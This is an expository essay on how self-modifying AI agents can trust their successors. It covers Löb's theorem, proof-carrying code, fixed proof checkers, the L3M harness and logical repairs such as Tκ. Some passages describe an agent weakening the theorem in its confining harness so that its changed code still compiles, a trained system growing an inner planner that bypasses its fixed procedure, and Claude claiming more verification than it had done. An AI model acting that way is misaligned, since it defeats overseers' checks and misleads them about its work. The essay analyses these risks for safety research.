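People change their minds, learn new skills and trust their future selves without having proved that their own reasoning is sound, so perhaps an AI system can do without the proof too. Muehlhauser put a version of this objection to Fallenstein. He imagined someone who feels sure he could make many modifications to his own mind while keeping his goals, given enough time to think about each one.

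Fallenstein doubts that a person could safely make a long series of deep changes to their own mind. The changes people make to themselves are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and an AI system that redesigned itself would probably go well beyond that difference. Someone may stop being a committed environmentalist, but hardly anyone comes to believe that morality requires all tools to be triangular. Muehlhauser adds that when he gave up fundamentalist Christianity, he began to treat evidence quite differently, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithms. If a person did make a long series of deep changes safely, Fallenstein expects they would do it by proving theorems and having a computer check the proofs.

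That last claim is a guess, based mainly on how small the risk per rewrite would have to be. Fallenstein has in mind an AI system that rewrites itself billions of times. If each of a billion rewrites carries a risk of one in 100 billion of corrupting the goal, the total risk is about 1 per cent. At one in a million per rewrite, failure is practically certain. Nobody can establish risks that small by running trials, because the system will be far more powerful than anything its builders can simulate. The only way Fallenstein knows to become that confident of an abstract conclusion is a formally checked proof.

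Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested instead using a martingale, a tool from statistics, to make a system's failures occur together. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is about 63 per cent. If all the steps fail in the same cases, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Fallenstein accepts that this allows somewhat larger risks but thinks the system would still need extreme confidence in most steps.

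How much risk a system can accept at each rewrite depends on the number of rewrites and on whether a mistake is permanent. A system that redesigned itself 1,000 times could accept a risk of one in 100,000 each time and still have about a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goal. If its builders could notice a corrupted goal and restore an earlier version, it could accept a much higher risk. The interview gives no reason to expect billions of rewrites, apart from the general expectation that each improvement will make the next one easier.

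There is also some doubt about whether self-modification is a separate problem. In the discussion under the announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a machine-learning graduate student points out that almost any form of learning changes the system that learns, so current algorithms modify themselves all the time. They do so without proving anything. But software written by people updates a network's weights in a fixed way, and people can test the result before they use it. The Löbian argument is about an agent that chooses the change and has to justify it alone.

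*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, goes further and denies that soundness is something to prove. No agent can justify its reasoning from the ground up, a problem familiar from David Hume's work on induction. The essay concludes that every reasoner, human or artificial, must believe without proof that its logic is sound, and must hold that belief outside the logic. A commenter replies that it's unclear how reading Löb's theorem differently is supposed to help.

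The essay seems right about people. Mathematicians who trust PA don't rely on a proof in PA that PA is sound. But the parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument acts only on theorems, so a belief that isn't a theorem can't lead it to build anything. Its designers would have to write a rule for how the belief affects its actions. One obvious rule is to approve a successor given a conditional proof, such as "if T is sound, then this successor is safe". An agent that accepts such proofs is in effect reasoning in T+1. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, it needs the soundness of T+1, so the regress repeats one level up. A better rule may exist, but finding it would mean solving the self-reference problem, which the essay's point about belief doesn't do.

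Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect the self-reference obstacle to block the development of AI, and they don't offer their proof-bound agents as a design for a real system. Yudkowsky has said the aim is to find a simple setting where something definite goes wrong, as a start on the vague problem of how an agent could pass on its standards for making decisions. Fallenstein likewise calls agents that act only on proofs a "toy model". A practical system would be uncertain about most things, and would use logic mainly to reason about how its own code would run on ideal hardware. For a part that recognises images, for example, it might prove only that the part always finishes within a certain number of steps.

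Besides the number of rewrites, Fallenstein gave Muehlhauser a second reason to think the work might apply to realistic systems. Löb's theorem is one of a family of results about self-reference that includes Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's on halting, and similar arguments rule out simple ways of reasoning about one's own probabilities. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason in probabilities, which weakens this second reason, at least for Löb's theorem itself. In 2013 Fallenstein hoped for insights that would lead to others, and admitted that such research was risky.

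The theorem is certain, but its importance depends on how people build the agents. It applies to a parent that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory and wants a successor free to do the same. Weaver notes that the problem is easier if the second agent is not allowed to act and only proves theorems for the first. The first agent can then examine each proof before anyone acts on it, and no longer has to vouch for proofs it hasn't seen. For a machine that rewrites itself, this arrangement could mean putting part of its source code off limits. Weaver writes that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent is to act on its own.

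## The case for checking each proof with a fixed checker

In Weaver's easier arrangement, one agent checks each of another's proofs before anyone acts on it. Programmers have used the same principle since the 1990s to run code from people they have no reason to trust.

### How a kernel can run a stranger's program

The kernel of an operating system controls the memory and the hardware, so a hostile program running inside it can damage everything else on the machine. Some programs run much faster there, however. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies such a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called the package proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

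1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, the axioms and inference rules that proofs may use, and a precondition, which is what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The supplier runs the procedure on the program. The resulting formula, the verification condition, states that the program never breaks the policy.
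3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the program together with the proof, which is the certificate.
4. The kernel works out the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the certificate proves that formula. If it does, the kernel runs the program without any further checks.

In their example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not 0. The kernel gives the program the tag's address, a, and the data word is eight bytes further on, at a + 8. This program adds 1 to the data if it is allowed to:

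| Line | Instruction | What the line needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute a + 8 | Nothing |
| 2 | Load the data from a + 8 | a + 8 is readable |
| 3 | Load the tag from (a + 8) − 8 | (a + 8) − 8 is readable |
| 4 | Add 1 to the loaded data | Nothing |
| 5 | If the tag is 0, skip line 6 | Nothing |
| 6 | Store the result at a + 8 | a + 8 is writable |
| 7 | Stop | Nothing |

The procedure starts at the last line and works upwards. Line 6 requires a + 8 to be writable. Line 5 weakens this to "writable if the tag is not 0", because the program skips the store when the tag is 0. Lines 3 and 2 add their own requirements. The verification condition is that, for every address a and every memory state, the precondition implies all the resulting requirements.

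The precondition guarantees that a and a + 8 are readable, and that a + 8 is writable if the tag is not 0. The only remaining step is to show that line 3, which reads from (a + 8) − 8, reads from a. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but the processor uses 64-bit numbers that wrap round to 0 when they get too large. The proof therefore also depends on a being a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition includes. Necula and Lee's checker confirmed the whole proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

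If someone deletes line 5 before the program reaches the kernel, the formula changes to require that a + 8 be writable whatever the tag is. The certificate doesn't prove that, so the kernel rejects the program. If someone instead changes line 4 to add 2, the formula stays the same and the kernel accepts the program. The program is still as safe as the original but no longer does its job, and the certificate doesn't rule this out because it covers only what the policy mentions.

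### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that decide whether to pass each packet arriving from a network to an application. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It could jump only forwards, which guarantees that it stops. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, from 8 to 47 instructions long, and ran them on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University.

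The certified filters were about ten times faster than the standard method, in which the kernel interprets the filter and checks each step as it runs. They were about 25 per cent faster than filters with a safety check inserted at every memory access. Each package of program and proof was 385 to 1,024 bytes long, and the kernel checked it in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. For one of the longer filters, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At about 1,000 packets a second, that took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

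Finding each proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and that was when everything went well. When Necula and Lee's theorem prover got stuck, a programmer had to add more arithmetic facts, for instance that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. If a proof uses such a fact as an axiom, the checker has to accept the axiom too. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula admits that they had chosen their arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as they needed them. A false rule would let even a checker with no bugs approve an unsafe program.

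The filters contained no loops. For a 39-instruction routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula doubted that proving finished programs this way would work at realistic sizes, and expected more from compilers that would build the proof while translating the program. An AI parent can similarly write the successor and the proof together. Finding proofs is also much less of an obstacle now that AI can produce one with millions of lines.

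### Fewer lines to trust

The kernel has to trust the checker, the rules, and the procedure that turns programs into formulas, but not the supplier, the compiler or the theorem prover. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure was 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system. A bug in it would make the supplier prove the wrong formula, and the kernel would then correctly check that proof.

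Appel removed the procedure. His policy describes the processor in higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as numbers. Each instruction is a relation between the machine's state before it runs and its state afterwards. An instruction that would break the policy, such as a load from a forbidden address, has no next state in this description, although the real processor would carry it out. A program is safe if it never reaches a state without a next state. The certificate must prove this, and must define and justify any other concept it uses.

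*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker with a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines. The trusted base was 36,000 lines in a Java system that used ordinary proof-carrying code, and between 50,000 and 200,000 lines in other Java systems. The first browsers that ran Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the 36,000-line base would contain about twelve such bugs, and the new checker's base about one.

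Most of what remains is specification, which people still have to read. It takes 1,865 lines to state the rules of logic and arithmetic, describe the processor and define safety. Only 105 of those lines define safety, because the policy just requires that a program run no illegal instruction and stay within its memory. A policy that described a useful goal would be longer, and nobody could get it from a processor manual.

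Another way to reduce the trusted base is to keep the procedure and prove it correct. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The user has to trust Isabelle instead.

### One proof at a time

A parent can treat its successor the way the kernel treats untrusted code. It keeps a checker for its own theory T and lets the successor act only through that checker. In the register example, the successor would submit the pair 2 and 6 with a proof in T that writing them meets the goal, and the checker would write the pair only if the proof was valid.

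This avoids Löb's theorem for a reason that is easy to state exactly. Let Proof(p, φ) be the sentence "p is a T-proof of φ". For any particular p and φ, T proves

Proof(p, φ) → φ.

For each particular p, T proves "Proof(p, φ) → φ". If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and so proves that anything implies φ. If p is not a proof of φ, T can carry out the check and prove that it isn't, and the implication follows trivially. Neither case assumes that T is sound. But T generally can't prove "for every p, Proof(p, φ) → φ", because that is the soundness schema again. Similarly, for each particular starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence terminates, but it can't prove that all Goodstein sequences do.

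Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe such a division of labour, in which an untrusted part proposes actions and a trusted part verifies them. The proposer can be a trained network, a program that guesses, or an adversary. It may use methods the parent doesn't understand, as long as it produces a proof in T.

The parent can also check new versions rather than single actions. Each new version then comes with a certificate that its code has some property, which must include sending all later versions through the same checker. This removes the descending chain of theories, because the thousandth version needs a certificate in T, just as the first did, and no version has to endorse a theory.

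The checker also still accepts only proofs in T, even if the successor comes to accept a stronger theory. Suppose T is PA and the successor can prove in its new theory that the Goodstein program always stops. It can't get that result certified, because PA has no proof of it. The successor can get a mathematical discovery certified only if it can prove it in the original theory, however good its reasons for accepting the new axioms are.

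Yudkowsky and Herreshoff caution that the division relies on proofs staying valid when someone adds new facts. Proofs in ordinary logic do, since whatever follows from ten axioms still follows from those ten and an eleventh. But new evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion. A successor may be 98 per cent sure that a chemical is harmless, then drop to 40 per cent on learning that the sample was contaminated. The earlier calculation contains no error, but it's no longer a good reason to act. A checker for such arguments would therefore also need to know what evidence the proposer had left out. This is much harder than checking steps, and a hostile proposer could exploit it by submitting only favourable evidence. Since most practical decisions involve uncertainty, this limits the method more than losing a few strong axioms does.

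### Where the missing step comes back

Suppose the parent is going to switch itself off and leave the proposer and the checker running. It must first establish that the pairs they write later will be right. It can prove that the checker accepts only valid T-proofs, but to conclude that the pairs are right, it again needs the soundness schema for T. Using a five-page checker instead of a 23,000-line one doesn't remove this need, because the difficulty lies in T rather than in the checker's code.

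A kernel's designers can prove its checker sound, so the kernel doesn't have to. Necula proves, in ordinary mathematics, that any program with a valid certificate reads only the memory it is allowed to read. Because the checker stays the same, one such proof covers every program it will ever accept. If each agent instead endorsed the next agent's theory, each endorsement would need its own proof.

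A parent can sometimes supply the outside argument itself. PA can't prove its own soundness schema, but it can prove the schema for any theory that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms. A parent that reasons in PA could install a checker for proofs in such a theory and prove that every program the checker accepts will follow the policy. If the policy forbids later versions from changing the checker or running any program it hasn't accepted, the parent's proof covers the entire chain. The checker's theory is weaker than PA, but it doesn't get weaker with each new version.

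This is the best version of the case for a fixed checker, and it seems sound for policies like those of the packet filters, which needed only basic logic and 64-bit arithmetic. However, the check guarantees only that the successor follows the policy, not that it serves the parent's goal, so a successor that never did anything would pass.

The problem also returns when a successor may replace the checker with one that accepts more proofs, because of a new axiom or rule of inference. There may be no proof in T that the addition is safe, and if there were one, the addition would usually only make proofs shorter. A faster checker that accepts exactly the same proofs is harmless, and the parent can prove that the two agree.

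Necula and Lee considered an engineering version of this question. They suggested that a supplier could propose a new safety policy while the system was running, and that the kernel could adopt it after determining that it implied some basic notion of safety. For new inference rules, this means showing that everything provable from them is safe. A year later, Necula wrote that he knew of no mechanical test for such claims in the framework he used. Appel's design gives suppliers some of the same freedom without changing the checker. A supplier who wants to use a new rule first proves it as a lemma in the fixed logic and includes that proof in the certificate. The rule can then save work, but anything proved with it could already be proved in the fixed logic.

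### Keeping one level fixed

A looser proposal is to fix some level of an AI system other than a proof checker, such as its learning procedure, and let everything below that level change. The system might become very powerful without ever redesigning the fixed level. Its designers could then study one learning procedure instead of every procedure its descendants might invent. Current neural networks roughly fit this description, since training changes the weights but not the update rule.

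The objection is that a fixed learning procedure may produce a system that isn't fixed. If nobody understands what the procedure has built, the trained system may contain a part that makes its own plans and has its own goals about self-improvement. That part could write a successor without using the official procedure. Knowing what training leads to in the long run wouldn't be enough, because an interesting system will be in use long before training gets that far. Supporters can answer that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would also cover its parts, but the proposal was supposed to make that guarantee easier to get.

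A proof checker does better on this point because its soundness doesn't depend on what the proposer contains. But if the proposer can affect the world without going through the checker, the certificates provide no assurance.

A fixed checker also limits how much a system can improve. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes an agent that finds acceptable solutions faster from one that can get new kinds of solution accepted. In Lu's experiment, small programs take four or eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each join uses AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1). The agent starts with AND at every join and must change operators to match a target table. Under the old permissions, it may change only the operators in the bottom row.

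Lu compared a search that tries candidates in a fixed order with one that stores every counterexample the checker returns and skips any candidate that fails on one of them. Over 36,864 paired runs, the second search needed far fewer calls to the checker. With eight inputs and permission to change any operator, the first averaged 1,094 calls and the second about 10. Yet both could reach the same 2,187 targets, and the same 81 under the old permissions.

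A better search would not have helped. Suppose the target for four inputs is 1 when the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the target is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into a 0, so the right half of the program gives 0 whichever operator the agent picks. The final operator is fixed at AND, so the whole program also gives 0. The agent can reach this target only if its permissions change.

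Lu also proves a general version. If the old checker would accept every task record that the successor's checker accepts, and the successor's default inputs stay within what the old rules allowed, then the successor can't solve any task by default that was out of reach under the old rules. As Lu says, the result is elementary and follows from the definitions, but it gives a parent a short list of places to look when a successor does something its predecessor could not have done. The experiment is far from real software. It involves no neural network, and its checker tries every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny programs. Lu treats the choice between successors as a separate problem, since staying within the old limits doesn't make one successor better than another.

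### An agent that writes its own tools

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to today's language models. L3M is a harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to files, networks and other agents, and its developers at Amazon wrote it in Lean. A model running in L3M can write itself new tools in Lean. Before offering a tool to the model, the harness checks that the code contains nothing unsafe, such as a new axiom. It also checks that the program's type lists every kind of access the program uses, and that the agent already has permission for each. For example, a tool that counts unfinished items in a folder needs permission only to read files.

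The type serves as the certificate, and Lean's type checker serves as the proof checker. Agents in L3M can also start other agents. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a new agent's initial permissions never exceed its parent's, and that no agent can grant itself permissions. The theorem doesn't require the child to have fewer permissions than its parent, so permissions need not shrink with each generation as the theories do in the descending chain. The parent only has to compare two lists of permissions and doesn't have to vouch for the child's later conclusions.

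The guarantees are correspondingly modest. They limit what a tool can do but don't show that using it was a good idea. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of individual checks but no safety theorem for a whole session, and their proofs don't rule out a malicious Lean file affecting the machine while the harness loads it. The trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, the Linux kernel, several other programs and the connection to the model's provider, so it is far larger than Appel's 2,700 lines.

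The restrictions also reduce the number of tasks the model can solve. On 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, Claude Opus 5 solved 41.7 per cent in L3M when it could run shell commands without review. When it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0 per cent. When it also lacked the tools it wrote for itself, it solved 24.3 per cent, so self-extension added about one task on this test. The same model solved 59.5 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, with all permission checks turned off. Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of the gap between L3M and Claude Code to L3M being new and untuned.

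L3M's source code is itself a Lean program, so an agent can work on improving the harness that confines it. If a change makes one of the proved properties false, the proof fails and the new version doesn't compile. But the agent could also weaken the theorem until the changed code satisfies it, and that version would compile. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must hold the specification and judge each candidate against it, including the assumptions its proofs rely on.

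## The case for changing the logic so that agents can trust their equals

A fixed checker holds every later version to the designers' original theory. Some logicians have looked instead for a theory that lets agents approve successors as capable as themselves without a checker. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory containing arithmetic can't prove its own soundness schema, so a repair has to weaken the schema, give up a law that Löb's proof relies on, or stop requiring proofs.

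### A chain of theories with no bottom

In the hierarchy of T+1, T+2 and so on, every chain of successors comes to an end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents includes a construction of Herreshoff's that goes down forever. It uses ZF, the set theory that serves as the usual foundation of mathematics. Let ψ(n) be the statement that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The theories are T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on, and T–n consists of PA and this axiom for each formula φ:

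ψ(n) → (□φ(x) → φ(x)), for every x

Here □ refers to proofs in the next theory, T–(n+1). If ZF is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking the numbers up to n one at a time. T–n therefore proves the soundness schema for T–(n+1). A parent that reasons in T–5 can approve a successor that reasons in T–6, which can approve one in T–7, and every agent in the chain has at least the full strength of PA.

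The theories are consistent if ZF is. By Gödel's theorem, adding the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent" to ZF doesn't produce a contradiction. In the enlarged theory, there is some number N at which the first contradiction in ZF appears. ψ(N) is then false, so the extra axioms of T–N hold trivially and T–N is as sound as PA. The axioms of T–(N−1) are therefore true, which makes the axioms of T–(N−2) true, and so on back to T–0.

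But the false axiom matters beyond the consistency proof, because every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows why. Let χ be the statement that all the theories prove this. Each T–n proves that χ implies the inconsistency of ZF, by the following argument. If χ holds, the next theory proves that ZF is inconsistent. Either the next theory can be trusted, or a contradiction in ZF has already turned up, and in both cases ZF is inconsistent. So if PA proved χ, every T–n would prove χ too, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent, which would make χ true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □χ → χ, where □ now refers to proofs in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ.

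The false theorem does no harm for some purposes. If a consistent theory that contains PA proves that a program never writes a wrong pair, then the program never does. If it did, PA could prove so by following the program up to the mistake, and the theory would contradict itself. The harm comes when the theories prove falsely that something *will* happen. An agent that reasons in T–n would trust a helper program that writes 2 immediately but writes 6 only after finding a contradiction in ZF, and the agent would lose 1,000 dollars.

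### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein's theory Tκ avoids false theorems of this kind and also lets every successor use the same theory as its parent. Its language has one extra symbol, κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory leaves open. The axioms are those of PA, with induction extended to formulas that mention κ, and this one for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)), for every x

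This time □ refers to proofs in Tκ itself. Tκ therefore trusts its own theorems after lowering κ by 1.

To use the theory, the designers have to state the goal with a countdown. Let S(t, k) mean that nothing goes wrong in the k steps that start at time t. In the register example, "wrong" could mean that somebody writes a wrong pair. An agent at time t may take an action only if Tκ proves that the action leads to S(t, κ). Suppose a parent is considering a successor that will take over one step later and follow the same rule. It can reason like this:

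1. The successor will take an action only if Tκ proves that the action leads to S(t + 1, κ).
2. If κ > 0, the axiom turns that proof into the conclusion that the action leads to S(t + 1, κ − 1).
3. Nothing goes wrong during the handover itself, which the parent can check. One safe step followed by κ − 1 safe steps makes κ safe steps, so S(t, κ) holds.
4. If κ = 0, S(t, κ) covers no steps and is true anyway.

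The parent has now proved what its rule requires. The proof does not depend on which action the successor will choose, so it respects the Vingean principle. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

Tκ is also sound, meaning its theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true. If the theorems are true when κ is 5, then the extra axioms are true when κ is 6, because each one is only the claim that a theorem holds with κ lowered by 1. The theorems are then true when κ is 6 as well, and the same step leads to 7 and every later number. Any theorem that doesn't mention κ is therefore true, so Tκ doesn't prove that ZF is inconsistent.

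This weakens the agent's guarantee. The agent can prove that things will go well for κ steps, but it can't prove that κ is more than 10, because κ could be 10. Its designers can see that the proof works for every value of κ and conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, but the agent can't draw that conclusion.

The countdown is also essential. Suppose the goal is only that the pair be right, with no mention of steps. From the successor's proof, the parent can then conclude only that the pair is right if κ > 0. If the parent accepts this weaker guarantee, a grandparent can conclude only that the pair is right if κ > 1, and the bound on κ rises with each generation. S(t, k) avoids this because one of the κ steps has already passed by the time the successor takes over. Goals of the form "nothing bad happens" fit this pattern easily, and Tκ looks like a real solution for them.

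Later work on model polymorphism carries a similar idea into a proof assistant.

### The procrastination paradox

A goal that something good should eventually happen is harder, and it provides a useful test for any repair. Suppose there is an endless sequence of agents, one for each day. Each can press a button, and each gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses it. Every agent follows the same rule, which is to press unless it can prove that a later agent will.

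Suppose each agent can trust the next one's proofs. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that somebody later will. Because it trusts any such proof, today's agent concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, and leaves it alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will. *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox*, an online post, traces the flaw to the argument's sequence of logical systems, one for each agent.

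Herreshoff's theories fail this test. T–n proves that T–(n+1) is sound, so each agent in the row trusts the next enough to procrastinate. Tκ passes because today's agent can prove only that somebody will press the button *if* κ > 0, and it can't remove the condition, so this argument doesn't justify waiting. No other argument can make all the agents wait, either. If they all waited, each would have a proof in Tκ of a false statement that doesn't mention κ, and Tκ has no such theorems.

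An endless row of agents is a fair test of these repairs, because they are meant to produce trust that can be passed on without limit. One reader of the post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many reasoning systems fail in them. The last agent would indeed press the button if there were a known last day. A designer can also change the goal instead of the logic. If pressing the button is worth 1 per cent less with each day of delay, a proof that somebody will press it eventually no longer justifies waiting.

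### Giving up a law of logic

Weaver shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that it isn't enough to keep the logic and change the rule for acting, so that the agent treats "T proves φ" as being as good as φ. The agent might prove "either φ is true or T proves φ" without proving either part, and so be unable to act, even though either part would justify acting. Deleting every "T proves" from a sentence before acting on it is worse. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting "PA proves that" from this sentence leaves "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false.

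Weaver instead adds the predicate "assertible" to the language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. One axiom is that if φ is true, then φ is assertible. Weaver leaves out the reverse axiom, that whatever is assertible is true, because adopting it would mean accepting all proofs as sound at once, including proofs that use it. He also gives up the law of excluded middle, "either A or not A", for sentences about assertibility. With either the reverse axiom or excluded middle in place, "this sentence is not assertible" would cause trouble, much as "this sentence is false" does.

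The resulting system proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. The parent can therefore prove that if the successor writes a pair, it is assertible that the pair is right. If the designers allow the parent to act on assertibility, it can approve the successor. But a successor with the same permission may act after proving only that a pair is assertibly right. The parent then learns that it is assertible that it is assertible that the pair is right, and it has no law for removing the extra layer. Another of Weaver's theorems makes the layers tolerable. If the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, however many layers are added. The designers can rely on this theorem, but the agent can't turn it into a law.

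The logician Dan Willard kept ordinary logic and weakened the arithmetic. His theories prove their own consistency, but they don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Gödel's argument codes sentences as very large numbers, and without a proof of that, a theory can't show that all the numbers the argument needs exist. Willard's theories can still confirm that 2 × 6 is 12. But an agent that can't prove that n × n exists for every n will struggle to reason about a program that runs for n × n steps. The parent also needs soundness, and consistency is only one instance of it.

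Sergei Artemov leaves PA as it is and questions how Gödel's theorem expresses consistency. He replaces the single sentence "no proof in PA ends in a contradiction" with a schema that has one statement for each proof. He gives a procedure that takes any proof in PA and builds a second proof, also in PA, that the first doesn't end in a contradiction. PA can also prove that the procedure always works. On this reading PA proves its own consistency, but it can't infer "all cases are true" from "each case is provable".

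The parent needs that step. Weaver gives a quick argument that any theory containing PA proves that, for every number, it can prove that the number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. If the number doesn't code such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. Even an inconsistent theory proves this result about itself, so proving it is no sign of reliability. Artemov's procedure does more, because it uses partial definitions of truth to examine each proof. But it still examines proofs one at a time, as a fixed checker does, and a parent that will be switched off needs to approve them all in advance.

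Ahrenbach, who showed that the usual logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's theorem, offers two logics that don't. Both drop positive introspection, the law that if you believe something, you believe that you believe it. They keep the laws that knowledge is true and that beliefs don't contradict one another. In one logic, an agent believes a statement only if it thinks it might *know* the statement. The other requires slightly less, only that the agent's evidence leaves this possible.

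Giving up introspection is reasonable for people, who often don't know what they believe, but harder for an agent that acts on proofs. The corresponding law for provability is □α → □□α, and a designer could remove it only by making the agent unable to check its own work.

### Degrees of belief

Löb's proof also fails if agents assign probabilities to their beliefs, because it relies on combining proofs. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of "if α then β" and 90 per cent sure of α may be only 80 per cent sure of β.

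Probabilities don't remove self-reference, however. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 0.5". If the agent gives G a probability of 0.3 and knows it, then it knows that G is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.7 and knows it, then it knows that G is false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way out, by letting the agent know its own probabilities to any precision but not exactly. Their reflection principle is, for any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b:

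If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

They proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities can satisfy this for all sentences at once. It gives G a probability of exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501 but doesn't know which side of 0.5 it is on, so G causes no contradiction. The drawbacks are that the agent is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities and that no computer can calculate the whole assignment.

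Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor developed reflective oracles, which let agents of this sort reason about one another. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski objects that the oracles rely on a kind of prophecy, since a computation can look ahead to the output of any other, including its own. A parent with such an oracle could look up what its successor will do, which would violate the Vingean principle.

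Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly to be practical. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell the statements, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader would exploit any pattern of mistakes in the prices that it could easily detect, so such patterns disappear over time.

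One pattern that disappears is a lack of trust in one's later self. Roughly, for any probability p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Conditional on its probability for φ next year being above 90 per cent, the inductor's current probability for φ is already at least about 90 per cent. This doesn't require access to next year's probability or the reasons behind it. The result is close to what the soundness schema was meant to give the parent, and it agrees with the Vingean principle. But the error shrinks to zero only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

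An inductor also trusts only a later version of itself. Demski and Anson Berns have been studying when one inductor should trust another, where the first models human scientific progress and the second models improving AI. They work mostly through Claude and ask it to check everything in Lean. In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski reports that these checks have several times exposed large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what it had verified. He also warns that the two-inductor model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, and that Lean can't check whether a model describes the world well.

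### When Löb's theorem helps

The online post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* tries to use Löb's theorem, whereas the repairs so far try to get round it. In its model, somebody asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it would accept another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. The post assumes that X can find out instantly whether PA proves a given statement.

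It is easy to write a winner that refuses all successors, or one that accepts only exact copies of itself. A program that accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner is more flexible, but for the usual reason it won't accept itself. A natural next attempt is:

Accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

X accepts itself under this rule, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. But X also accepts every loser. Let φ be "X accepts Y". By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So if PA proved φ, it would also prove "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and X would accept Y. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ for every Y.

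The post's solution counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The new rule is:

Accept Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps. X also accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. The earlier trick no longer works, because accepting Y shows only that Y is safe for one step fewer than X. The post raises the possibility that the rule is related to Fallenstein's Tκ, and both drop one step at the same point in the argument.

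X proves only that its successor is no worse than itself, which may be all that a parent needs to prove. It never proves that it is a winner. The designers, who trust PA, have to establish that themselves, so if they get the first program wrong, the rule won't correct the mistake.

Löb's theorem is more directly useful when two programs that can read each other's code must decide whether to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting therefore gives a higher score whatever the other player does. A program can avoid this problem by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but changing even a comment in one copy's code would end the cooperation.

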